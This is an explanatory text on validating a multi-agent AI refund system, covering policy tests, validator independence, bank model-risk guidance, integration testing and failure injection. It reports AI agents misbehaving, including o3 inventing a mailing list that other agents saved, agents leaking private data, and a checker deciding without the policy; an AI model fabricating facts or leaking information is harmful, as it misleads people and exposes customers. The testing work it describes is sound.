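IMDA recommends testing execution accuracy, policy adherence and tool use before deployment. To measure accuracy, testers compare the agent's decisions with known answers. To test tool use, they compare the logged calls with the calls the case required. They also compare the arguments (the values the agent passes to the tool), because a checker agent can choose the right tool and still write an approval for order 48213 when the case concerns 48231.

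To test whether an agent follows a policy, Tuan and Sanyal generate at least two scenarios for each rule in the policy, one in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should catch a violation. If a rule contains a number, they add cases just above and just below it, such as claims on day 30 and day 31 for a 30-day deadline.

Generated scenarios can leave many rules untested. In Tuan and Sanyal's trial, with 1,800 scenarios and 125 regulatory requirements, their method covered 48.3% of the requirements, while a common method that invents customer types covered 33.1%. They could not show that their method outperformed simply prompting a model for scenarios. A returns policy is much shorter than banking law, so the retailer can list its clauses and count the tests for each one by hand.

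Testers should also send the agent malformed inputs, such as an empty delivery date, a date in the future or two items in a field meant for one. An agent that fills the gap with a plausible guess is more dangerous than one that crashes, because a crash stops the case.

Testing whether the agent stops when unsure requires two groups of cases. In the first, the record does not contain enough information for a decision, so the agent should refer the case to staff. In the second, the case looks difficult but the policy gives a clear answer, so the agent should decide it. Without the second group, an agent that referred every case would get a perfect score, even though staff would still have to decide them all.

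### Why the path matters as well as the answer

If nine in ten past claims were valid, a checker that approved every claim would be right 90% of the time. Good final answers are therefore weak evidence that the agent follows the policy. An agent can also reach the right answer in an unacceptable way. It might read fifty other customers' orders to decide one case. Or it might approve $180 by mistake and then correct the amount to $40, by which time the payment agent could have paid the $180.

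Tuan and Sanyal count a run as compliant only if every step stays within the envelope. Testers should state such requirements as rules, because requiring an exact sequence of steps would fail agents that work well. For example, the checker may open either the order or the policy first, as long as it opens both before it writes an approval.

An agent may open the policy without using it, so testers can check by giving it the same claim under two versions of the policy. A claim made on day 20 should succeed when the policy allows 30 days and fail when it allows 14.

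### A test sheet for the policy checker

The validators fill in the first three columns before the tests and the last two afterwards. The results here are invented.

| Test | Cases | Passes if | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 149 different past claims, whose outcomes two members of staff have confirmed | No wrong approvals and at most 5 wrong refusals | 0 wrong approvals, 3 wrong refusals | Pass |
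| Path | Logs of the same 149 runs | The checker opens the order and the policy before every decision | It skipped the policy in 11 runs | Fail |
| Tool arguments | 20 customers with two similar orders | Every approval names the order in the case | 20 correct | Pass |
| Deadline | 20 claims on day 30 and 20 on day 31 | It approves the first group and refuses the second | 40 correct | Pass |
| Changed policy | 20 claims on day 20, under a test policy that allows 14 days | It refuses all of them | It approved 3 | Fail |
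| Malformed records | 20 cases with missing, future or contradictory dates | It refers all of them and writes no approval | 20 referred | Pass |
| Pressure | 20 late claims with remarks such as "your manager already agreed" | It refuses all of them | 20 refused | Pass |
| Uncertainty | 20 complaints too vague to judge, 20 that only look vague | It refers at least 19 of the first group and at most 3 of the second | 19 and 2 referred | Pass |
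| Missing tool | 20 cases in which the policy page does not load | It refers all of them | It decided 2 anyway | Fail |

The 149 clean runs show with 95% confidence that the checker wrongly approves fewer than 2% of such claims. The retailer's 1% limit applies to the whole system, which has its own test.

All three failures have the same cause. The builders had copied the 30-day rule into the checker's instructions, so it sometimes decided without opening the policy. Because the real policy also allows 30 days, no past claim was wrongly approved, and a gate based only on final answers would have passed the checker. But if the retailer shortened the deadline, the checker would keep approving some claims under the old rule.

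The checker passed six of nine tests but still fails the gate, because an average across the rows would hide the fault. The builders can delete the rule from the instructions and have the approval store reject any approval unless the log records that the checker opened the current policy. The second repair changes a handoff, so that part of the design goes back to review. The validators then need new claims for the repeat test.

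### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Each of the three kinds of independence in the IEEE 1012 standard prevents a different failure.

Technical independence means the validators form their own understanding of the problem. They write the expected answers from the published returns policy, not from the builders' test file. They use their own tools where they can and check any they share with the builders. If both teams count wrong refunds with the same script, and the script ignores partial refunds, both will miss those errors.

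Managerial independence means that the validators choose what to examine, how and when, and can send their findings to senior management without the builders' approval. People often breach this independence politely. For example, a project manager might say that the payment agent is too simple to need testing, or ask to "check the wording" of a draft report.

Financial independence means that someone outside the project controls the testing budget. Otherwise, if the project runs late, its managers can spend that money on development and leave validators with, for example, four days to do three weeks of planned work.

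The standard calls for all three in full only for the most critical systems, such as those whose failure could kill people. A refund system capped at $20,000 a day doesn't need that. The retailer could reasonably let the validators share a department's budget with the builders, but it should not let the builders edit the report.

### What bank regulators ask of validators

Banks have more experience of independent validation than most industries, because they have long used statistical models to set loan terms and estimate losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can get a model changed, which the regulators said depends on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. Under the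 guidance, validators should generally be people who neither develop nor use the model and have no stake in whether it passes. Developers could do some of the validation work, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge, for which reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. The regulators now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how a bank structures its risk management, though they still warn about conflicts of interest between development and validation groups. The consultancy Management Solutions, in *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, describes this as a more flexible approach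 to organisational independence.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the regulators expect it to tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and to consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A retailer could apply the same exception by letting an unvalidated checker recommend refunds while staff approve each one.

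A footnote in the current guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to determine suitable controls through their own governance. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans for a request for information that would cover banks' use of generative and agentic AI. A vendor who advertises an agent as "SR 11-7 compliant" is citing withdrawn guidance, and the guidance that replaced it excludes agentic AI.

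In October 2026, US regulators were asking banks what limits they place on agents, and whether they can audit the agents' decisions and shut them down, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It bases risk on the consequences of a use and the agent's autonomy, and suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant "more independent validation". By this measure, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents, so the payment agent deserves attention even if its task looks trivial.

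Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says the framework imposes nothing new on banks. The law firm also reports the OCC's view that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its behaviour changes when someone updates the model or its prompts. None of these documents applies to a retailer, but their questions about competence, stake and influence are useful for judging any validator.

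### A second team, an outside firm or the vendor's report

| Source of evidence | Access it needs | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal second team | Contract, instructions, logs, model version and test environment | Knows the business and can repeat tests after each change | Shares managers, and often assumptions, with the builders |
| External assessor | The same, under a confidentiality agreement, with the right to choose cases and report directly to management | Has experience of other companies' failures and fewer internal loyalties | Costs more, needs time to learn the system and may want repeat business |
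| Vendor's own report | For the retailer: raw results, test cases, exact version and settings, known failures, and the right to rerun tests | Covers parts that the retailer cannot inspect | The vendor chose the tests and profits from a good result |

An external assessor who sees only a demonstration can't do much more than a customer could. The assessor needs the tool logs to check the agent's sequence of actions, and also needs its instructions and model version to reproduce a failure. If the builders refuse this access to protect confidentiality, the assessor should record the refusal in the report and give no verdict on the affected tests.

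The retailer probably rents the language model behind its agents, so it will have to rely on a vendor to some extent. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still treats validation of their products, by internal or outside parties, as an important part of managing model risk. A vendor's benchmark results can help the retailer choose a model, but they don't show how well the model applies this retailer's policy. A model with a high average score on customer service tasks could still misinterpret the word "damaged".

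A vendor's report also goes out of date quickly. If the vendor changes the model but keeps its name, every agent that runs on it is effectively a new version. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists contract terms the OCC wants banks to consider, including advance notice of material changes and the right to monitor, test, restrict or stop using the system. The retailer should ask for the same terms, and for the option to keep using the old version until it has tested the new one.

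PwC suggests that each agent may need its own identifier and version in a register, along with its purpose, thresholds and validation history. The assembled system gets a separate entry. A pass then applies to a specific version of the checker, and anyone can see when the version in production no longer matches the one that passed.

### Objections to independent validation

Cost is the most common complaint, and the banks' experience partly supports it. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the 2011 guidance led to heavy spending on periodic validation, documentation and organisational structures. Industry feedback and recent OCC comments also indicated that it was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks. PwC estimates that validating a bank's risk model typically takes one to three months. At that pace,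 validating four agents one after another would take four months to a year.

Regulators ask for less validation where less is at stake. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025) lets community banks tailor how they validate models and how often. A retailer can do the same. Suppose an experienced colleague from another team spends 15 days validating the checker and the payment agent, which costs $9,000 at $600 a day. If the average refund is $45, a fault that doubled wrong refunds from 100 to 200 a month would cost another $4,500 a month. The validation would pay for itself if it prevented two months of such losses. An outside firm that charged $80,000 would be much harder to justify. For the orchestrator, which can neither approve refunds nor pay them, a colleague could review only the builders' own tests.

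Expertise is also scarce. The few people who understand returns, language models and software testing are probably building the system, but the validators can divide these skills between them. A customer service manager can write the expected answers, and a developer from the online shop can run the tests and read the logs. They need someone senior to back them, because the Federal Reserve's third condition, the standing to effect change, is the one that two junior colleagues are most likely to lack.

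A more serious objection is that outsiders know less about the system. The builders know that the courier records delivery times in another time zone, which can shift a delivery to the next day, but a validator may never think of it. Some of that ignorance is useful because an outsider reads the policy as a customer would, without the interpretations the team has grown used to. To benefit from both perspectives, the validators can write their cases and expected answers before they talk to the builders, then spend a day with them looking for gaps. The builders may propose more cases but may not remove any.

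Independent validation can still become a formality. Warning signs include a test file that contains only the builders' cases, expected answers copied from the agent's own output, and a report written after management announced the launch date. If the validators have never blocked an agent, they may not have the power to do so.

### Can an AI model act as validator?

A language model can write hundreds of boundary cases in an hour and read every log, while a person may read only 30 logs. It also has no career stake in the launch. But whoever writes its instructions decides what it checks, so a model under the builders' control has no managerial independence.

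Its technical independence is doubtful too. Models tend to share wrong answers, as the figures on redundant agents in the design review showed, so a validating model may accept the same misreading of the policy that the checker made. Tuan and Sanyal cite research in which model judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on open-ended quality, but were biased by the order of the answers and favoured longer answers and their own output. Tuan and Sanyal expect less bias on narrow yes-or-no questions, but leave calibration against human judgement to future work.

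Delegation can also go so far that nobody checks the validator. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the report of the Singapore meeting on AI safety research that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. People may then struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

The retailer can measure what an AI validator misses by planting known faults. It might prepare 20 faulty versions of the checker, such as one with a 45-day deadline and another that ignores missing dates. If the model catches 12, the retailer can't rely on it alone. Even if it catches all 20, it could still miss up to 14% of similar faults at 95% confidence. The model can propose test cases and flag suspicious logs, but people should set the expected answers, review a sample of the logs it did not flag and sign the result. The same faults would also be a fair test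 of a human validator.

### What remains unproven when every agent passes

If all four agents have met their contracts, assume-guarantee reasoning can help determine whether that proves anything about the system. Computer scientists have used this method since the early 1980s. Each part guarantees that its output will satisfy G if its inputs satisfy assumption A. If the part before it always produces outputs that satisfy A, the two together guarantee G, which can be shown without running them together.

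For refunds, A might be "the form describes the claim correctly" and G might be "the checker approves nothing outside the policy". If the reader always produces a correct form, and the checker satisfies G whenever the form is correct, the checker will never approve a claim outside the policy.

The argument can fail when agents depend on each other. Suppose the orchestrator is guaranteed to send the right case if the checker's last status report was correct, and the checker is guaranteed to report correctly if it received the right case. Both can be wrong without violating either guarantee. Researchers have rules for handling this circularity, which typically require each guarantee to depend only on earlier steps and the system to start correctly.

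The method is less able to show that an agent always meets a requirement when the agent is built on a language model. Tuan and Sanyal point out that model checking, which searches a system's possible states for violations, assumes well-defined transition functions when applied to multi-agent systems. These are rules that fix what can follow from each state, and nobody can write one down for an agent built on a language model. Testing can't show that the agent always meets the requirement, because a finite number of runs without failures shows only that failures are rare.

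Error rates can partly replace certainties. If the reader gets at most 0.5% of forms wrong, and the checker wrongly approves at most 0.5% of claims when the form is correct, together they wrongly approve at most 1%, the sum of the two rates, whether or not their errors are related. But the checker's 0.5% applies only to the mix of cases in its test. Suppose it wrongly approves 0.2% of clear cases and 5% of borderline ones. If 6% of the test cases are borderline, its average is 0.49%. Then the reader starts to quote only one sentence from each complaint. The quotations are accurate, but they give the checker less detail, so 20% of cases are now borderline. The checker's rate rises to 1.16%, although nobody has modified either agent since it passed and neither has broken its contract.

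A contract also contains only the assumptions someone thought of. The Federal Reserve asks banks to assess the risk of their models in aggregate as well as individually, because models interact and may rely on the same data, methods or assumptions. If all four refund agents run on one language model, an update to that model can change all of them at once.

Assume-guarantee reasoning still works well where ordinary code enforces the guarantee. The payment service rejects any payment without a matching approval, and only the checker's identity can write approvals, so nobody can use the refund function without an approval from the checker's account, whatever the email contains or the models produce. The approvals could still violate the policy, depending on how the checker handles the forms that the reader actually writes. Testers have to connect the reader to the checker to measure that.

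## Integration testing of the assembled system

Testers can measure how the checker handles the reader's forms by running the same 200 emails twice, first with forms that a person completed correctly and then with the reader's own. If the checker wrongly approves two claims in the first run and seven in the second, the handoff probably accounts for most of the difference, even though both agents passed their own tests.

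*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such faults into 14 failure modes, a classification that many later studies use. The paper applies it to 1,642 traces (step-by-step records of runs) from seven multi-agent frameworks. System design, such as unclear roles, accounted for 44.2% of the failures and weak checking of results for 23.5%. The remaining 32.3% were the coordination failures mentioned in the design review. The frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. Those rates are weak evidence about a refund system in 2026, because the tasks were mostly programming, maths and general knowledge, and the models are now outdated. The proportions are more useful, since over half of the failures were in coordination and checking, and tests of single agents mostly miss such failures.

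### How an early error reaches the payment

Information can be lost when one agent hands work to another, and the receiving agent may invent a replacement. In Cemri and colleagues' data, 6.8% of failures involved an agent that didn't ask for clarification when it should have. Messages can also arrive in the wrong format. In *MASLab* (2025), format errors made up 22% to 57% of the failures of one multi-agent method running on a small model, depending on the test set. Ordinary code can reject a malformed message, but it can't detect that a correctly formatted date was invented.

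In a cascading failure, later agents accept such an error and build on it. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured this in a chain of three agents. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solved the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak ran eight combinations of three models on 673 questions. The planner's error rate was the strongest predictor of failure. It ranged from under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming questions to 40% for GPT-4o on exam questions.

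Barrak reports that later agents repaired errors at rates of only 1.3% to 10%, but the paper's totals suggest somewhat more repair. Planners made 901 errors in 5,384 runs, and about 690 final answers were wrong, so the later agents reduced the number of errors by roughly a quarter. The first step also mattered partly because of the study's design, in which all three agents answered the same question and the planner went first. The reader agent in the refund system is in a similar position, though, because if it picks the wrong one of a customer's two orders, every later agent works on the wrong order.

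Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, looked for local errors in 1,828 traces. A language model labelled the errors, and people checked a sample. Of 3,044 errors, an orchestrator dealt with 9.8%, another agent of equal rank repaired 1.4%, and 17.6% were passed on unrepaired. In most other cases, the error was trivial, or the agent that made it corrected it or found a way around it. A retailer that relies on the checker to notice the reader's mistakes therefore depends on repair by an agent of equal rank, which was the rarest kind in these traces.

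Recovery from errors also separates successful runs from failed ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates between agents with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of debates in each group, but the agents stuck to a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. Refund agents pass work along instead of debating it, so these rates don't apply to them, but testers can still count the errors and record who caught each one.

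### Shared records, leaks and repeated actions

Agents can also mislead each other through files and memory. The best-documented case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event to celebrate a story they had written. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with the list's name.

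All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk. The agents also came to believe they had lost sign-ups for the event. In a message that appears in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, an organiser told them that one agent had probably made this up and the rest had saved it to memory.

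This is a single case with older models, but it shows why a correction may not be enough. The false claim was in several memories and a file, so an agent that accepted the correction could meet the claim again an hour later. Reid and colleagues call this shared-understanding drift, and point out that mixing models did not prevent it, since the agents came from different companies. Repeated summaries make the problem worse. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that an agent can often check its own logs within a session, but after enough summaries only the conclusion survives and the next agent takes it as given.

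In the refund system, the case record could serve the same role as the empty file. Suppose a customer writes "your manager said this would be fine", and the orchestrator summarises it as "manager approved exception". When the customer writes again, the checker finds the exception in the retailer's own records. Restoring the database before every request keeps test runs independent, but it would hide this fault. Testers therefore also need runs in which a few invented customers write repeatedly over a simulated month, with no resets.

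Running one request at a time also hides leaks between customers. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which agents that summarised meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions. They also cite research suggesting that models get worse at withholding information as conversations grow longer. Testers can give each invented customer a unique phrase, such as a street name that doesn't exist, and run 20 long cases at once. They can then search every form, record and reply for phrases that belong to another customer.

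Overlapping cases can also cause duplicate payments. Suppose a customer sends the same claim twice, two seconds apart, and the system opens two cases. In both, the code correctly confirms that the order hasn't been refunded yet. The checker writes two approvals, and the payment agent uses both. The payment service rejects a second payment for the same case, but these payments have different case numbers, so both go through. To prevent this, the service needs to lock the order and item before it pays.

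Loops are less harmful to customers but can be expensive. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents with agents in production, including runaway loops and unlimited retries. An out-of-office reply could start a loop here if the system asks for an order number, receives the automatic reply without one, and asks again. A limit of, say, 12 handoffs per case would stop the loop and send the case to staff.

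### From pairs of agents to whole requests

The design review's map permits only a few connections, so testers can check them one at a time. They connect the reader to the orchestrator, then the orchestrator to the checker, and finally the checker to the payment agent through the approval store. In each test, the second agent receives the first agent's actual output. Then testers connect all four agents. If a fault appears only when the payment agent is added, they can start by looking there.

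The scenarios for whole requests come from the design review's failure list. Each row needs at least one, apart from rows that require testers to cause a fault deliberately, which belong to failure injection. A scenario specifies the starting state, the emails, and the expected state of every outside system at the end. These examples cover the failures described above:

| Failure | Scenario | Check after the run |
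| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost or invented information | The email contains a fact that the order record lacks | Every value in the approval comes from a named source |
| Cascading failure | The customer has two similar orders and describes one of them | The refund is for the order in the email |
| Drift | A customer claims a manager's approval, then writes three more times | No record presents the claim as a fact |
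| Leak between customers | 20 long cases run at once, each with a unique phrase | No phrase appears in another customer's case |
| Duplicate action | The same claim arrives twice within two seconds | The ledger contains one payment |
| Loop | An automatic reply answers every question | The case reaches staff within 12 handoffs |
| Incomplete result | The customer asks about a kettle and a toaster | The payment and the reply deal with both |

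After each run, code checks every message against its required format. It also compares the outside systems with the snapshot taken before the run. For a valid $40 claim, the comparison should show one new ledger entry, one used approval, one email to the customer and one closed case. Any other change fails the scenario until somebody explains it.

Each handoff needs a log entry with the case number, the time, the versions of both agents and the exact content of the message, because a reader could not tell from "case passed to checker" alone that a field was missing. Reid and colleagues also recommend logging what the receiving agent inferred from the message, since without this nobody can tell where an invented value came from.

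The last check should compare the outcome with the customer's original email, not the reader's form, because if the form left out the toaster, a refund for the kettle alone would still match it. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall task objective, task success rose by 15.6%. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents that produced a confident probability because no later agent checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

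### A missing purchase date

In this invented case, a customer returns a kettle she no longer wants. She bought it in one of the retailer's shops, where the tills don't send purchase dates to the order database. The policy allows returns of shop purchases within 30 days, and she writes on day 48.

| Step | What happened | What the log contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The customer's email reached the reader on 20 July | "I've posted back the kettle I bought in your shop on 2 June" |
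| 2 | The reader sent its form to the orchestrator | Order, item and reason; purchase date blank |
| 3 | The orchestrator created the case record and left out the blank field | Order, item, reason; "date: 20 July", the day the case opened |
| 4 | The checker opened the order, the case record and the policy | Inference: "purchased 20 July, 0 days ago"; approval for $40 |
| 5 | The orchestrator sent the payment agent the case number | Case number only |
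| 6 | The payment service found a matching approval and paid | $40 to the card used in the shop |

The refund was wrong even though it went to the right card, for the right item, with a valid approval. The reader had passed its individual tests because its contract made the purchase date optional, on the assumption that the order database would supply it. The checker had correctly referred all 20 cases with malformed records to staff. But the validators had written those records by hand and left out the day the case opened, so the checker had no other date to use.

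The missed check was at step 3. The design review required that an empty purchase date stop a case, but no one had written the code to enforce it. If 300 of the 10,000 monthly requests concern shop purchases and a third of those arrive late, this fault alone could use up the retailer's allowance of 100 wrong refunds.

People can disagree about which agent to blame. Barrak's method assigns a failure to the earliest agent whose mistake nobody repaired, here the reader agent. Someone else might choose the checker, because it made up the date. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators independently attributed each failure to an agent and a step, discussed the uncertain traces, and accepted a label only when all three agreed. Reid and colleagues add that some failures have no decisive step, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions.

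Testers learn more from replaying the case than from arguing about it. They restore the state before a suspect step, correct that step and let the system continue. Here, adding the date at step 2 leads to a refusal, while keeping the blank field visible at step 3 leads the checker to refer the case to staff. Testers should also replay the case without any correction, since the result may change by chance. In one configuration tested by Huang and colleagues, 42% of failed runs succeeded when replayed unchanged and 49% succeeded after an error was corrected, which was not a clear improvement. In another configuration, correction raised the success rate from 1% to 47%, which is good evidence that the corrected errors mattered.

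The corrected handoff looks like this:

| Field | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase date | Optional; the orchestrator drops it if blank | Required; either a date or "unknown" |
| Source of the date | Not recorded | Order database, till receipt or customer's statement |
| Day the case opened | Called "date" and visible to the checker | Called "case_opened" and hidden from the checker |
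| Check on arrival | None | Code sends the case to staff unless the date comes from the retailer's own records |

The source field is necessary because copying the date from the email would fix only this case. A customer who wrote "2 July" instead of "2 June" would still get the money. With the new handoff, a staff member looks up the till receipt and refuses the claim. Because the repair changes three agents' contracts, it also reopens the design review and the individual validation of those agents.

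Reading logs takes time, but automated tools are getting better at helping with it. In *EAIR* (2026), an auditing agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol inspected 100 traces from seven frameworks and found at least one problem in each framework. The agent cited evidence from the trace for every finding, so a person can check each one quickly. The study does not establish how many faults the agent missed.

### What blocks the move to staging

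The 299 replayed requests that measure the error rate run later, in staging. The decision at this gate therefore rests on the scenarios, and the system should stay out of staging if any of these conditions holds:

- a scenario ended in a wrong payment or revealed one customer's information to another, even once in several repeats
- a severe failure on the design review's list has neither a completed scenario nor a planned failure injection test
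- code accepted a message with a required field missing
- an outside system changed in a way that nobody can explain
- a failure disappeared when testers ran the scenario again, and nobody found its cause
- a person from outside the team could not reconstruct ten randomly chosen cases from the logs

An awkward reply or an unnecessary referral to staff need not block the move, as long as referrals stay within their own limit.

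Teams are most tempted to ignore the fifth condition, because a clean second run can look like proof that the fault is fixed. Five runs will miss a fault that occurs in one run out of ten 59% of the time. The scenarios that guard against wrong payments and leaks should therefore be run 29 times, as the zero-failure rule requires for a 10% fault rate.

### When success and agreement mislead

Developers tend to base their first scenarios on how they expect the system to work, with a complete email, a customer who wants one thing, and a recent claim. A team can run 40 such scenarios and learn very little about how the system handles missing dates. It helps to count the scenarios that should end in a refusal, a referral or a stop.

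Even with a varied set of scenarios, testers can miss errors if they examine only the failed runs. Huang and colleagues found at least one local error in 54.3% of successful runs. Of the 225 errors in those runs, 51 were passed on without repair, yet the final result was still right. In the refund system, the checker could wrongly use the day the case opened for every shop purchase and still decide correctly whenever the customer wrote within 30 days. Testers should therefore also read a sample of traces from runs that passed.

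Agreement between models can be equally misleading. In a false consensus, several agents settle on the same wrong answer and treat their agreement as confirmation. One cause is that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, which is the figure used in the design review. That result covers 71 models on questions with four options, where chance would give 33%. For 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so using two excellent models doesn't solve the problem.

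A majority vote among models can discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%.

The other cause is conformity. Agents that see each other's answers tend to adopt the apparent majority view. Pitre and colleagues found premature consensus in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. If a design uses a vote, Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the other agents' answers until each has given its own.

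Shared errors are especially hard to see in refund decisions, because a claim is either payable or not, so two models that both get it wrong always agree. Suppose the checker gets 20 of 1,000 claims wrong, and testers use a second model to confirm its decisions. The second model also gets 20 wrong, including 12 of the same claims, so the two disagree on 16. Testers who investigate only those 16 will find eight of the checker's errors and accept the other 12 as correct. If they also checked a random 100 of the 984 agreed decisions against the order records and the policy, they would have about a 73% chance of finding at least one of the 12.

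## Failure injection: breaking parts of the system on purpose

Some failures listed in the design review almost never happen during a normal test. If the payment service sends a refund but loses the reply once in 20,000 requests, a tester would wait about two months to see it. In failure injection, the tester causes the fault instead of waiting for it, then checks whether the rest of the system contains it.

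Engineers first used failure injection on hardware, emulating faults in processors and memory. Chaos engineering, which applies it to live software, grew out of Netflix's Simian Army, according to *ReliabilityBench* (2026). One Netflix program, Chaos Monkey, switched off servers at random to check that new ones started automatically. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) attributes up to 92% of critical failures to bad error handling, and ordinary tests rarely run the code that handles errors. Chaos engineers prefer to test the live system because they don't have to build a realistic copy of it, but a retailer that hasn't launched yet has to use a staging environment.

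Failure injection belongs in integration testing rather than red-teaming because it simulates accidents. Accidental faults, such as lost messages, don't adapt to the system, so testers can list them, repeat them and estimate how often they occur. Red-team attackers pick the worst moment and change tactics when they fail, so a system that survives 100 random time-outs may still fail when an attacker times one deliberately. Failure injection also needs the assembled system, because the component that stops a fault from spreading is usually not the one that failed.

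### Faults to inject, layer by layer

| Layer | Fault | How to cause it | Safe behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Time-out | Let the payment service pay, then suppress its reply | The ledger shows one payment and the case closes as paid |
| Tools | Error | Return a server error for every policy lookup | The checker refers the case to staff |
| Tools | Stale data | Give the checker yesterday's copy of the order database | The payment service refuses a second refund on an order |
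| Tools | Plausible but wrong data | Move a delivery date by ten days | Code finds the conflict with the courier's record |
| Messages | Lost | Drop the reader's form | The case goes to staff after a set time |
| Messages | Duplicated | Deliver a payment request twice | The ledger shows one payment |
| Messages | Reordered | Deliver a customer's correction before the original claim | The correction still counts |
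| Messages | Truncated | Cut the form off after the order number | Code rejects the form |
| Agents | Crash | Kill the checker halfway through a case | No approval exists until a new check finishes |
| Agents | Wrong output | Swap the order for the same customer's other order | A later check stops the payment |
| Agents | Endless loop | Make the orchestrator return every case to the reader | The case reaches staff within 12 handoffs |
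| Agents | Changed model version | Switch the checker to a newer model | The system refuses a version without a validation record |
| Shared memory | False entry | Write "manager approved exception" into a case record | The checker applies the normal policy |
| People | Absent approver | Leave referred cases unanswered for three days | The cases wait, and someone gets an alert |
| People | Approver who accepts everything | Replace the approver with a script that always agrees | Code still blocks new accounts and repeat refunds |

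How long a fault lasts also matters. The tool presented in AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* corrupts the replies that agents get from their language model. It can do this once to imitate a network glitch, on every call to imitate an expired key, on 30% of calls to imitate an unstable connection, or on only the first three calls to imitate a rate limit. Retrying solves a network glitch but not an expired key, so a team that injects only single failures may overestimate what retries can do.

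Obvious faults, such as crashes, are often the least dangerous. In AgentChaos's experiments, agents detected crashes and time-outs and retried, while truncated replies did the most damage. Its diagnostic methods correctly identified truncation only 4.3% of the time. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more than 29,000 runs of multi-agent systems with disturbed messages. A failure counts as silent here if the system continues without an immediate error signal and fails later. Among failures with complete records, 76.2% of those caused by partly delivered content were silent, while none of those caused by the complete loss of the final handoff were. In one run, the verifying agent accepted a message that was missing three required evidence fields. A team with time to test only a few faults should therefore start with truncated messages and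 believable wrong values.

### Running an injection

The test for a lost payment reply could go like this:

1. Write down the safe behaviour before the test. Guidance in AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* asks for criteria on which fallback should start, how much degradation is acceptable and how long recovery may take.
2. Run the case without a fault, using the same test software. Zhou and colleagues sent clean runs through their fault injector too, but left the messages unchanged, so the injector itself couldn't explain any difference.
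3. Inject one fault at a known point, here after the payment enters the ledger and before the reply reaches the payment agent.
4. Confirm that the fault took effect. Zhou and colleagues excluded 318 of 16,200 planned faults because they never reached their target. If they had counted those runs as survived faults, the systems would have looked more robust.
5. Record what the system did, using the ledger and other outside records.
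6. Restore the starting state and repeat the test, then move on to combinations of faults.

The log should show where testers injected faults. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks the fault on the log entry for the affected message or model call. Without the mark, someone reading the log later may investigate a delay that a colleague caused on purpose. The agents shouldn't see the mark, because they would then know they are in a test.

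### Detection, containment and recovery

Detection is the share of injected faults that the system flags. Containment is the share of faults that cause no forbidden outcome, such as a wrong payment. Recovery is the share of faults after which the case still reaches the right result and all records agree. An alarm raised after a wrong payment has gone out counts as detection without containment. If the system stops a valid claim and passes it to staff, it has contained the fault but hasn't recovered until someone pays the customer.

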